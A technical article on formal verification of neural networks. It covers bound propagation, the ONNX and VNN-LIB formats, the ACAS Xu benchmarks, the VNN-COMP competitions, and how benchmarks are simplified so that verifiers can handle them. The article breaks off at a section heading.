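# The gap between research verification tools and production neural networks in safety-critical machine learning

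## What a verifier checks and what a deployed model is

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves over a whole set of inputs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets from examples. The function takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, applies successive layers of simple arithmetic, and returns another list of numbers, such as a score for each possible label. Testing evaluates the function one input at a time. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove a statement about every input in a set or to find an input for which the statement is false.

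Work on such proofs began with control systems. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, models an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. The network uses five measurements, including the distance to another aircraft and the relative speed, to select one of five advisories: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the software also specified properties the network should have. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

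Research groups built most verifiers. Companies that put networks into products use different software: training frameworks, file converters, compilers and runtimes. A network passes through several of these programs before it runs in a vehicle or medical device, and a verifier reads it at only one point.

### The verification problem

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the problem with a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. For a network f, the verifier has to decide whether

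∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

that is, whether every input x that satisfies P leads to an output that satisfies Q. In the ACAS Xu example, P confines each of the five measurements to an interval and Q excludes the advisory "clear of conflict". For an image classifier the usual property is robustness: P admits every image within a small distance ε of a given image, and Q requires the same label for all of them.

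A counterexample is an input for which P holds and Q fails. One counterexample is enough to disprove the property, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. Proving that no counterexample exists is much harder because the proof has to cover the entire input set. The problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

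A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown". *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) calls a verifier sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples genuine, and complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses narrower definitions that concern only the answer "true". A sound verifier returns "true" only where the property holds, and a complete verifier returns "true" wherever it holds. Under these narrower definitions, a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound and one that always returned "true" would be complete, so either quality is of little use alone. Safety work prioritizes soundness because a wrong "true" gives false assurance, while an "unknown" leaves the engineer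 no worse informed.

### Interval bounds and splitting

The verifiers that lead the field's annual competition all depend on bound propagation, which starts from the permitted range of each input and computes, layer by layer, ranges that must contain every value the network can take. In the simplest form, interval arithmetic, the sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. The most common non-linear step in these networks is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Because a larger input to the ReLU never gives a smaller output, applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval.

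A network with one input and two hidden units shows how this works and where it falls short. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = relu(x), h₂ = relu(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Both x and −x range over [−1, 1], so interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for both h₁ and h₂, and therefore [0, 2] for y. The network computes the absolute value of x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range because it does not account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same x. For y to equal 2, h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

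*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes this effect under its established name, the dependency problem. Its example is a small steering network whose output must be at most 20. Plain interval arithmetic gives an output range of [0, 22], although the network can never reach 22.

Loose bounds of this kind are still sound, because they contain every true value, but they can be too loose to prove a property that holds. Suppose the network above must satisfy y ≤ 1.5. It does so for every permitted x, but the interval [0, 2] does not establish this, so the verifier has to return "unknown". The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that such approximate methods can produce proofs of correctness, but a failed attempt leaves open whether the property holds.

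Splitting the input range at 0 removes the looseness in this case. On [−1, 0], h₁ is exactly 0 and h₂ lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. On [0, 1], h₂ is exactly 0 and h₁ lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover all the permitted inputs, which proves that y ≤ 1.5 for every one of them.

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure. Boetius and colleagues describe it as a loop over a list of input regions. The list starts with only the full input set. The verifier takes a region from the list and computes bounds for it. If the bounds prove the property there, it discards the region. If they show that the whole region violates the property, every point in it is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region and returns the parts to the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds everywhere. With the false requirement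 y ≤ 0.5, the procedure soon reaches the region [−1, −0.75], where y is at least 0.75, and stops with a counterexample.

Halving the input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which takes five measurements as input, but *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the method becomes far less efficient as the number of inputs grows. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving each range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ regions. Later verifiers therefore often split on the ReLUs inside the network. One branch assumes that the value entering a ReLU is negative and the other that it is not, so the ReLU is linear within each branch. *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that a verifier can examine every possible branch with sound bounds and still be incomplete, unless its bounding method also checks whether the assumptions in a branch are compatible with each other.

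Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Wang and colleagues carry linear formulas in the inputs through the network instead of numbers, which narrows the steering network's bounds from [0, 22] to [6, 16]. This would not help with the absolute-value network, because the input to each of its ReLUs can be positive or negative, and their method then falls back on plain intervals.

All these methods need a bounding rule for every elementary operation in the network, a requirement that matters a great deal outside the laboratory. Bound propagation treats the network as a chain of these operations, so a single one without a rule stops the propagation, however harmless that operation may be. Cordeiro and colleagues report that developers typically write a separate module for each new type of operation, work they call tedious, repetitive and error-prone.

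### The ONNX file

Most verifiers read networks in the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) format, which many training frameworks can produce and many runtimes can execute. An ONNX file stores a network as a graph in which each node applies one standard operator, such as Relu, Conv (a convolution, common in image networks) or Gemm (a matrix multiplication with an optional addition). An ONNX file represents the absolute-value network as follows.

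| Part of the file | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| File-format version | The version of the ONNX format itself | 13 |
| Opset number | The version of the operator definitions | 25 |
| Nodes | The operators, in an order in which they can run | Gemm, Relu, Gemm |
| Initialisers | The stored weights | (1, −1) for the first Gemm, (1, 1) for the second |
| Inputs and outputs | Names, number types and tensor shapes | x and y, each a 32-bit number in a 1 × 1 tensor |

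A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and its shape is the list of their sizes. When an input of one node has the same name as an output of an earlier node, the value flows from that output to the input. The graph must not contain cycles. A size in a shape can be a number, a name such as "N", or blank. Names and blanks suit a program that handles batches of any size, but a verifier that assigns bounds to every element needs the exact number of elements.

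The same function can have more than one graph. The absolute-value network could also be built from a Neg node that reverses the sign of x, two Relu nodes and an Add node, with no stored weights. A verifier with rules only for Gemm and Relu would accept the graph in the table and reject this one, although both compute |x|.

The two version numbers in the table belong to ONNX release 1.20, and they change independently. Under the ONNX versioning rules, the format version rises when the file structure changes, and the opset number rises when an operator is added, removed or given a new meaning. A change in an operator's behaviour counts as a new meaning even if its inputs and outputs look the same. A node marked "Mean" can therefore stand for different calculations in files that declare different opsets, which makes the opset number part of the model's meaning. Opset numbers also rise quickly,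 and the release notes of ONNX 1.22 already list operators for opset 27. Even a fixed opset number does not settle every detail, because ONNX has no formal semantics.

### From training code to hardware

A typical model passes through the following steps, and the verifier branches off in the middle.

```
training code → exporter → ONNX file → optimiser or compiler → runtime → hardware
                               ↓
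                           verifier
```

A developer trains the network in a framework such as PyTorch, and an exporter then translates it into ONNX. There are now two networks, the trained one, f, and the one in the ONNX file, which Cordeiro and colleagues write as f*. They describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified, and they observe that most verification papers assume a guarantee about f* also covers f.

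The verifier parses the exported ONNX file, rebuilds the graph in its own internal form and applies its own interpretation of each operator. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, notes that most verifiers work from exported files and interpret the operators outside the training framework.

The deployed model goes through further steps before it runs. An optimiser may merge neighbouring nodes to save time, such as a convolution and the normalisation after it. *Sync optimizer opset versions with CPU kernel registrations*, a source code change to the widely used ONNX Runtime, extended several of these mergers to models with opset 22 and above, so the opset number in a file can affect how the runtime rearranges the graph. A compiler may instead translate the whole graph into machine code for a particular chip, and a developer may convert the weights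 to 8-bit integers to make the model run faster. The ONNX specification expressly leaves the method of execution open and lists interpreters, code generators and pure hardware as possible implementations.

The runtime makes further choices while the model runs. For a single convolution, it may use a plain loop, a matrix multiplication or one of two faster algebraic methods, and on a graphics processor the selection can vary between runs. The ONNX file records none of these choices. It also usually omits preprocessing, such as resizing an image or rescaling a sensor reading, so a proof that covers the complete system must account for those operations separately.

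### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is that the verifier cannot read the model and returns an error instead of a proof. The file may contain an operator for which the tool has no rule, declare an opset that the tool does not support, or leave a tensor shape unspecified. Production software has similar problems. The ONNX specification requires an implementation to support every operator in the sets that a model declares or else reject the model, and few implementations support them all. On ONNX's *backend scoreboard* of May 2026, ONNX Runtime covers 187 of 201 operators, and tract, a smaller inference engine, covers 109. Texas Instruments' *TVM ONNX frontend fails with ONNX 1.20* (2026) reports that a compiler for the company's chips stopped working because the new ONNX release had removed a software module that the compiler used. A deployed model by definition runs on at least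 one runtime, but verifying it requires a second tool that supports the same operators in the same versions.

A different failure occurs when the verifier reads a model that is not the deployed one. The exporter may have altered the function, or an engineer may have replaced unsupported operators to get the file through the verifier. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes another case. The first version of VNN-LIB, the common language for writing properties, assumed a single network, so users with properties about several networks merged them into one ONNX file, and the verifier analysed a file that nobody deployed. A proof about an altered model can be correct, but it applies to the deployed model only if someone also shows that the two compute the same function. This failure produces no error message, and it often starts when someone tries to fix a file the verifier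 can't read, since the usual fix is to change the model.

Even when the verifier and the runtime start from the same file, the verifier may prove a property of a function that the deployed program does not compute exactly. Verifiers generally analyze the network as a function on real numbers, while the program rounds its numbers and may add them in a varying order. Szász and colleagues therefore call the deployed network "a fundamentally different mathematical object". They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the output in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the program can produce in its actual environment. Better file support does not remove this difference, which arises after the verifier has loaded the file.

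## From one file format per tool to a shared one, 2017–2021

In 2017 a group at Stanford University published Reluplex, a verifier for networks with ReLUs, and tested it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Each of these has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex read the ACAS Xu networks from a text format made for them, and many later verifiers used their own formats. One shared format for networks and another for properties came into general use in 2021, when the field's annual competition required them.

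### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu networks were a possible replacement for a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advisories. The table needs more than 2 GB of memory, a concern for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that an array of 45 networks can replace the table and needs less than 3 MB.

An advisory depends on seven quantities. The designers limited two of them to fixed values: five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. They trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Every network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores each of the five possible advisories, and the one with the lowest score is the best.

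Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and turns the weights between layers into linear equations. The search starts from an assignment that satisfies the equations but may put variables outside their limits or break the relation between a ReLU's input and output. Reluplex corrects these violations one at a time. After correcting the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into that ReLU's two linear cases.

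Reluplex tests a property by searching for a counterexample. It returns SAT (satisfiable) if it finds one and UNSAT if it proves that none exists.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Property 1 concerns a distant and much slower aircraft and requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total and ran out of time on the other four. Property 2 covers the same encounters and requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score, which marks the worst option. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample to property 8 was more serious because the network disagreed with the lookup table on that input, a discrepancy that simulations had also shown.

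### The .nnet format and its scaling constants

The .nnet format dates from 2016 and is plain text. After some comment lines, a file gives the number and sizes of the layers and the minimum, maximum, mean and range for each input. The weights and biases follow, layer by layer. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. Every .nnet network consists of fully connected layers with ReLUs, so the file has no field for layer type and cannot store a convolution or a pooling step as such.

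The means and ranges record how the developers scaled the data before training. Each input x enters the network as

x′ = (x − mean) / range.

One more mean and range apply to all the outputs. Because the file contains these constants, a program that reads it can accept a distance in feet and an angle in radians and convert them itself.

An ONNX graph applies this scaling only if the scaling has its own nodes or is built into the weights. If a converter copies only the original weights and biases, users have to scale the values in their properties themselves. *Add ACAS XU property #1 in why3 syntax* (Alberti, 2021) gives the input limits of property 1 in scaled form. Property 2 has the same input limits, which appear below in both forms.

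| Input | Physical units | Scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 55,947.691 to 60,760 ft | 0.6 to 0.6798577687 |
| Angle to the other aircraft | −π to π rad | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Heading of the other aircraft | −π to π rad | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 1,145 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 0 to 60 ft/s | −0.5 to −0.45 |

The two columns are enough to recover the scaling constants. For the aircraft's own speed, a difference of 55 ft/s corresponds to a difference of 0.05 in scaled form, so the range is 1,100 ft/s. Using that range with any pair of original and scaled values gives a mean of 650 ft/s.

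Suppose an engineer writes the distance limits in feet for a network that expects scaled values. The verifier then examines inputs near 56,000, although no distance in the training range exceeds about 0.68 after scaling. If the engineer instead writes scaled limits where feet are expected, the property describes an aircraft less than a foot away. Both queries are valid input to the verifier, since each sets lower and upper limits on five numbers. It may therefore return a valid proof about encounters that never occur.

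Both conventions are in use. An ACAS Xu example from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, uses ONNX networks that accept physical units directly. The .nnet reader of Marabou, a later verifier built around the Reluplex procedure, can either adjust the network's parameters to include the scaling or leave them unchanged, in which case users must write properties in scaled form. To include the scaling in a first layer with weights W and biases b, the reader can replace each weight Wᵢⱼ by Wᵢⱼ/rangeⱼ and subtract Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ·meanⱼ/rangeⱼ from bᵢ, so that the new layer gives the same result for physical inputs as the old one did for scaled inputs.

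Engineers must also account for the scaling of the outputs. Property 2 is unaffected because it only compares scores with each other, and scaling them all by the same mean and range does not change their order. Property 1 has a fixed limit of 1,500, so an engineer who scales the inputs but not this limit tests a different property.

### Thirteen verifiers and their formats

By 2021, researchers had published more than 20 verification algorithms. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, compared the inputs that 13 verifiers accepted.

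| Verifiers | Network format | Where the user states the property |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | .nnet | The verifier's source code |
| Neurify | Its own variant of .nnet | The verifier's source code |
| Planet, BaB, BaBSB | RLV | The RLV file |
| MIPVerify | Julia code | Julia code |
| DeepZono, DeepPoly, RefineZono, RefinePoly (all in the ERAN toolkit) | Part of ONNX, or two ERAN formats | Python code |
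| Marabou | .nnet, or part of ONNX | Python code |
| nnenum | Part of ONNX | Python code |
| VeriNet | Part of ONNX, or Neurify's format | Python code |

Seven of the 13 tools could read ONNX, but each supported only some of its operators. ERAN supported 22, nnenum 15, and Marabou and VeriNet 12 each. Properties were even less portable. Reluplex had a custom version of its program for each ACAS Xu property, and Neurify users had to add code and recompile the verifier to check a new kind of property.

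A benchmark usually existed only in the format of the verifier that introduced it. ACAS Xu spread because researchers kept converting it, into RLV for BaB and BaBSB and into ONNX for RefineZono. In RefineZono, the properties were again part of the code. Researchers working on other verifiers neglected Neurify's benchmark for a self-driving car network, which Shriver and colleagues attribute to its format.

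Conversion could also change the network. Planet's Collision Detection benchmark contains a max-pooling layer, which returns the largest of several values. To convert the benchmark to Reluplex's format, researchers replaced this layer with fully connected layers and ReLUs, using the identity max(a, b) = b + relu(a − b). The result is a different graph from the original.

### How DNNV connected them

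DNNV is a program that gives users a common interface to the verifiers. The user supplies an ONNX network, a property and the name of a verifier. DNNV simplifies the network, rewrites the property if necessary, translates both into the verifier's format and runs the verifier. If the verifier reports a counterexample, DNNV runs the network on it to confirm the violation. Users write properties in DNNP, a small language inside Python, so a property can reuse the code that loaded and scaled the training data. In Shriver and colleagues' example for images of clothing, the property file includes the mean and standard deviation.

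The simplifications replace operators that few verifiers support with more common ones. For example, after training, batch normalisation multiplies each value by a constant s and adds a constant t. If the layer before it computes Wx + b, a single layer with weights sW and bias sb + t can replace both. DNNV also removes nodes that have no effect, turns a matrix multiplication followed by an addition into one Gemm, merges certain neighbouring layers, and attaches separate padding to the convolution or pooling step after it. These changes preserve the function in exact arithmetic, although rounding may differ slightly.

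Property reduction is for verifiers that accept only one kind of property. DNNV negates the property and breaks the result into cases, each a list of linear inequalities on the outputs. It then adds two layers to the network for each case. For example, Property 2 of ACAS Xu is violated when Y₀, the score for "clear of conflict", is at least as large as each of the other scores, Y₁ to Y₄. The first new layer computes relu(Yᵢ − Y₀) for each i from 1 to 4, and all four values are zero exactly when there is a violation. The second new layer outputs their sum and a constant zero. The verifier then has to prove only that the sum is always greater than zero, a comparison of two outputs that even a tool limited to robustness can handle.

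To measure the benefit, Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks from the published evaluations of the 13 verifiers. They counted how many of the 247 pairs of verifier and benchmark ran out of the box, and how many ran with DNNV. They excluded 24 pairs because the benchmark contained activation functions other than ReLU that the verifier could not handle. Of the remaining 223 pairs, 68 (30%) worked without DNNV and 166 (74%) worked with it. Planet went from supporting 5 benchmarks to 16, and nnenum from 1 to 13.

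Much of the incompatibility therefore came from formats and notation, which translation could remove without changing the proof methods. The figures measure whether a verifier can start on a problem, not whether it can solve it. The shares fall to 28% and 67% if the excluded pairs are counted. The benchmarks came from verification papers, so the study gives no estimate for networks in commercial use.

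### The competition adopts ONNX and VNN-LIB

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) began in 2020 as a friendly event in which participants ran their own tools and reported the results. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes a stricter second edition, in which the organisers ran all twelve entries themselves on rented Amazon machines. Every network came as an ONNX file and every property as a VNN-LIB file. To take part, the nnenum team added support for VNN-LIB, and the team behind the Julia tool NV.jl added support for both formats.

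VNN-LIB borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, the common language of general-purpose logic solvers. On the website of VNN-COMP, the organisers give greater standardisation of benchmarks and model formats as a goal and cite SMT-LIB as a precedent. The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax or semantics, which Roy and colleagues set out to supply in version 2.0, but it was simple enough for many teams to adopt quickly. The variables X_0, X_1 and so on stand for the network's inputs, and Y_0, Y_1 and so on for its outputs. For property 2, with scaled inputs, the assertions are:

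```
; distance
(assert (>= X_0 0.6))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6798577687))
; the two angles
(assert (>= X_1 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_1 0.5))
(assert (>= X_2 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
; own speed
(assert (>= X_3 0.45))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
; speed of the other aircraft
(assert (>= X_4 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_4 -0.45))
; "clear of conflict" has the highest score
(assert (>= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (>= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (>= Y_0 Y_3))
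(assert (>= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The last four lines state the opposite of what the network should do, so any values that meet all the assertions form a counterexample. If the verifier proves that no such values exist, the property holds. Reluplex solved the same problem and returned SAT or UNSAT.

A robustness query for an image classifier tests whether at least one wrong label scores as high as the correct one. It therefore contains one comparison for each wrong label, joined by "or".

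The convention is easy to get backwards. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, give a cruise-control example whose output constraint is the desired range of acceleration, from −3 to 1. Under the competition's reading, a verifier given that constraint would search for an input on which the controller behaves well, so the answer "satisfiable" would not indicate a problem.

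### What the 2021 rules fixed and what they left open

Each instance in the competition consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Teams had to provide a script that ran their tool on these three items, and scripts that automated the installation as far as possible. A correct answer earned 10 points, or only 1 if simple random tests or attacks could find the violation. Teams lost 100 points for a wrong answer.

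The organisers could then give every tool the same files. ACAS Xu became 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. On one instance of property 2, five tools returned a proof within the limit, the fastest in 6.4 seconds. Later editions kept the formats. The 2022 edition added an automatic evaluation pipeline, described in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists ONNX and VNN-LIB as the standard.

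The 2021 rules did not require tools to output counterexamples, so when several tools contradicted each other, the organisers had no direct way to check a claimed violation. They considered a majority vote, but the category scores they reported counted an answer as wrong only if a single tool disagreed with all the others. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the lone tool may have been right.

The rules also didn't specify which operators a tool must accept. A 2021 draft of VNN-LIB covered 17 ONNX operators, and Demarchi and colleagues published a list of 21 in 2023. They chose these operators partly because their meaning was well enough understood, and they left residual networks, in which some values skip over layers, for a later version. But the competition's 2021 benchmarks already included residual networks. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN had proposed them because many tools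 were "hard-coded to handle feedforward networks only".

The entrants varied widely in which networks they supported. DNNF, which only searches for counterexamples and loads its networks through DNNV, listed 25 supported ONNX operators. OVAL handled fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs and two kinds of pooling. Four tools entered all nine benchmarks, and one entered only ACAS Xu. Seven of the twelve did not enter the residual-network benchmark, although its networks came in the required ONNX format.

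## Operators that verifiers cannot handle, and benchmarks rebuilt to avoid them, 2021–2026

From 2021 on, every verifier in the competition received the same ONNX files, but each could analyse only the operators for which its developers had written rules. Writing such a rule takes more work than writing the code to execute the operator, so researchers have often changed the model instead of the verifier, by replacing layers, shrinking networks or moving parts of a property into the network. Researchers now measure the field's progress partly on these altered models.

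### What a new operator requires

A runtime can compute the sine of an input by calling a standard mathematical function, but a verifier needs a rule that bounds every possible output over a range of inputs. Evaluating the two ends of the range is enough for the ReLU but unsound for the sine, which is 0 at both ends of [0, π] and reaches 1 in the middle. A correct rule for the sine has to check whether the range contains a peak or a trough. A rule for the tangent must also handle vertical asymptotes.

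Plain intervals are often too loose, so the leading verifiers use linear bounds, which enclose the output between two linear functions of the input. Suppose the input x of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u. The output z then satisfies

αx ≤ z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line through the function's values at l and u. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the lower slopes to tighten the final result. A developer who adds another function has to derive a pair of lines for every possible position of the range and make sure that the function never crosses them.

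α,β-CROWN takes its bounds from a library called auto_LiRPA. The user defines the network's ordinary computation, and the library goes through the graph and derives bounds for each node, much as a training framework derives gradients. The manual calls the method "significantly more complicated than backpropagation", the standard procedure for gradients. According to the project's release notes, auto_LiRPA gained its optimisable bounds for sine, cosine, tangent and GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers, in September 2023.

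Some verifiers translate operators into logic. They can describe a ReLU exactly with two linear cases, but no finite set of linear pieces describes the sine exactly, so the developer has to approximate it or use a solver for non-linear arithmetic. Branch and bound also needs a rule for splitting operators. The obvious place to split a ReLU is zero, but for a curved function the developer must decide where to split and which operator to split first.

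Bounding rules are also harder to test than a runtime's operators. Comparing an operator's output with another implementation's reveals mistakes, but a bounding rule can be right for most ranges and wrong for a few. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales that Ladner and colleagues describe, runs sampled inputs through the network and checks that the results lie within the computed bounds. This check can expose a faulty rule, but it cannot prove a rule correct, however many inputs are sampled.

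SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, needs no bounding rules because it treats the network as a black box. It evaluates the network at many points and searches around the most extreme outputs, so when it reports that a property holds, the answer depends on the points it tried. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 55 SobolBox answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, or 437 when they allowed a small numerical tolerance in checking the counterexamples of all tools.

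### The product of two variables

Multiplication is awkward for a verifier, though a runtime does it easily. Let z = xy, with x in [0, 2] and y in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic multiplies the ends of the two ranges and gives [−2, 2] for z. The standard linear bounds, which Garth McCormick published in 1976, are tighter. Each uses the fact that the product of two nonnegative quantities is nonnegative. For example, x ≥ 0 and y + 1 ≥ 0, so x(y + 1) ≥ 0, which gives xy ≥ −x.

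| Product that cannot be negative | Resulting inequality | At x = 1, y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x(y + 1) | z ≥ −x | z ≥ −1 |
| (2 − x)(1 − y) | z ≥ x + 2y − 2 | z ≥ −1 |
| x(1 − y) | z ≤ x | z ≤ 1 |
| (2 − x)(y + 1) | z ≤ 2 − x + 2y | z ≤ 1 |

At x = 1 and y = 0, the true product is 0, but the four inequalities allow anything in [−1, 1]. No better linear inequalities exist for these ranges, so the verifier can only improve the result by splitting.

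If the verifier splits the range of x at 1, the bounds become exact at x = 1 but remain loose elsewhere. On the half where x lies in [0, 1], the inequalities at x = 0.5 and y = 0 allow the product xy to take any value in [−0.5, 0.5]. The widest gap between the bounds is half the product of the widths of the two ranges, so the split reduces it from 2 · 2 / 2 = 2 to 1 · 2 / 2 = 1. Each further halving of a range halves the widest gap but never closes it, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear on each side of a single split at zero.

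In ordinary layers, one factor is a stored weight, which has a range of width zero, so the formula gives a gap of zero. ONNX uses the same operator, MatMul, whether one of the matrices is stored or the network computes both. A verifier that lists MatMul as supported may therefore accept it only when one matrix is stored.

### Attention and layer normalisation

Every transformer uses attention, an operation that is hard to verify. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes three lists of numbers for each patch: a query, a key and a value. To score patch j for patch i, attention multiplies the query of i by the key of j, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking exponentials and dividing each by their sum. The network then multiplies these weights by the values. In both rounds of multiplication,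 both factors depend on the image. A verifier needs bounds for these products, the exponential and the division, and the looseness from each step carries over into the next.

Transformers usually also contain layer normalisation. Batch normalisation is easy to verify because its constants are fixed after training. Layer normalisation computes its constants anew from each input. For values x₁ to xₙ with mean μ and variance σ², it returns

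yᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + βᵢ,

where γᵢ and βᵢ are stored and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The verifier has to bound squares, a square root and a quotient whose two parts depend on the same inputs.

The smallest example of normalisation has two values, a and b, each in [0, 1]. With d = (a − b)/2, the normalised values are d/√(d² + ε) and its negative, and both always lie between −1 and 1. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately finds that the numerator lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and that, with ε = 0.00001, the denominator can be as small as 0.0032. It therefore obtains a range of about [−158, 158]. This is a severe case of the dependency problem from interval arithmetic, and the error would carry through a network with several such layers.

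### Shapes, branches and documented failures

Other operators involve no difficult mathematics. Reshape, Transpose, Slice and Unsqueeze only move numbers or relabel dimensions, so a verifier can do the same to the lower and upper bounds. But it has to know the sizes and positions involved, which newer files may leave to be calculated while the model runs. For example, the positions where Unsqueeze adds dimensions of size 1 were fixed in the node itself until opset 13, but since then they have been an input that another node can compute.

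Production tools have trouble with such changes too. A user of Edge Impulse, a platform that puts models on small devices, reported a failed conversion in a post titled *Unsqueeze version 13 is not implemented in ONNX file*. Qualcomm's *supported onnx ops*, a list for the chipmaker's conversion software, covers eight versions of Reshape, but only with one of the operator's options at its default setting. The software accepts the operator Shape, which returns a tensor's dimensions, only at conversion time. This restriction is acceptable in chip software because users normally know the input size in advance.

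Sizes that depend on the input values are harder for a verifier to handle. Suppose a Slice node keeps the first k numbers of a list and the network calculates k. If k can be 2 or 3 within the input region, the output has two elements for some inputs and three for others, and no single list of bounds fits both. The verifier would have to treat each value of k separately. In 2026, Agate, a new verifier by DNNV's lead developer David Shriver, handled most common ONNX operators but none whose output shape depends on the input values.

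The ONNX operator If runs one of two subgraphs depending on a condition, and Loop repeats a subgraph. A runtime follows only one path through an If, but a verifier has to analyse both when the condition is true for some permitted inputs and false for others, and then combine the results. The number of times a Loop repeats may also vary between permitted inputs.

Developers of other verifiers document narrower limits. The team behind Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, told Ladner and colleagues that it supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. SobolBox returns "unknown" for networks with more than 21,201 inputs because its method of choosing sample points cannot handle more.

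The α,β-CROWN developers maintain a program that converts ONNX files into PyTorch models, based on version 4.0.1 of an older converter. Its documentation, Verified-Intelligence's *ONNX to PyTorch*, warns that batch sizes above 1 "could deliver unexpected results". This limit could affect results without any error message, and a proof about a changed network would do more harm than an outright rejection.

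### Networks that researchers simplified

The 2025 competition report describes a vision transformer benchmark called ViT, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed to encourage work on attention. Because such networks are difficult to verify, the team cut the number of layers and attention heads and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The benchmark has two networks, one with two layers and one with three, and both have three attention heads. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of the test images correctly. Training for robustness probably accounts for part of that low accuracy.

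The team also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample or a simple bounding method found a proof. Of the remaining 200 robustness properties, α,β-CROWN proved 125, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. These results show real progress on attention, since the networks still contain its products and softmax. They don't cover layer normalisation, which an engineer would also need to handle to verify an ordinary vision transformer.

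The same team's YOLO benchmark is a version of the object detector YOLOv2. The team replaced the backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network. The modified detector takes a 52 by 52 pixel image and predicts five bounding boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, 845 in total, so its output is still structured like that of a real detector. The property requires that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence after any permitted change to the image.

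NN4Sys contains networks that replace parts of computer systems. One of them is a learned index, which predicts where a database stores a record. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, and the output of the first decides which network in the next stage runs. The benchmark's proposers call this "switch" operation inconvenient or unsupported for verification. They trained one larger network to replace the whole tree, so the benchmark tests a network with different weights and no branch.

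TLL Verify Bench needed a different change. A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups and then the maximum of those minima. Its natural graph has many parallel paths, but many tools accept only a single chain of fully connected layers. The proposer therefore stacked the paths. If two paths have weight matrices A and B at the same depth, one larger layer can compute both:

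```
A  0
0  B
```

Combining the layers of separate paths into one layer preserves the function but fills the weight matrices with zeros. With k paths of equal size, the combined layer has k times as many entries as the separate layers together, and only one entry in k belongs to an actual path. The largest networks in the benchmark have 67 million parameters, although they have only two inputs and one output.

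### Properties that researchers moved into the network

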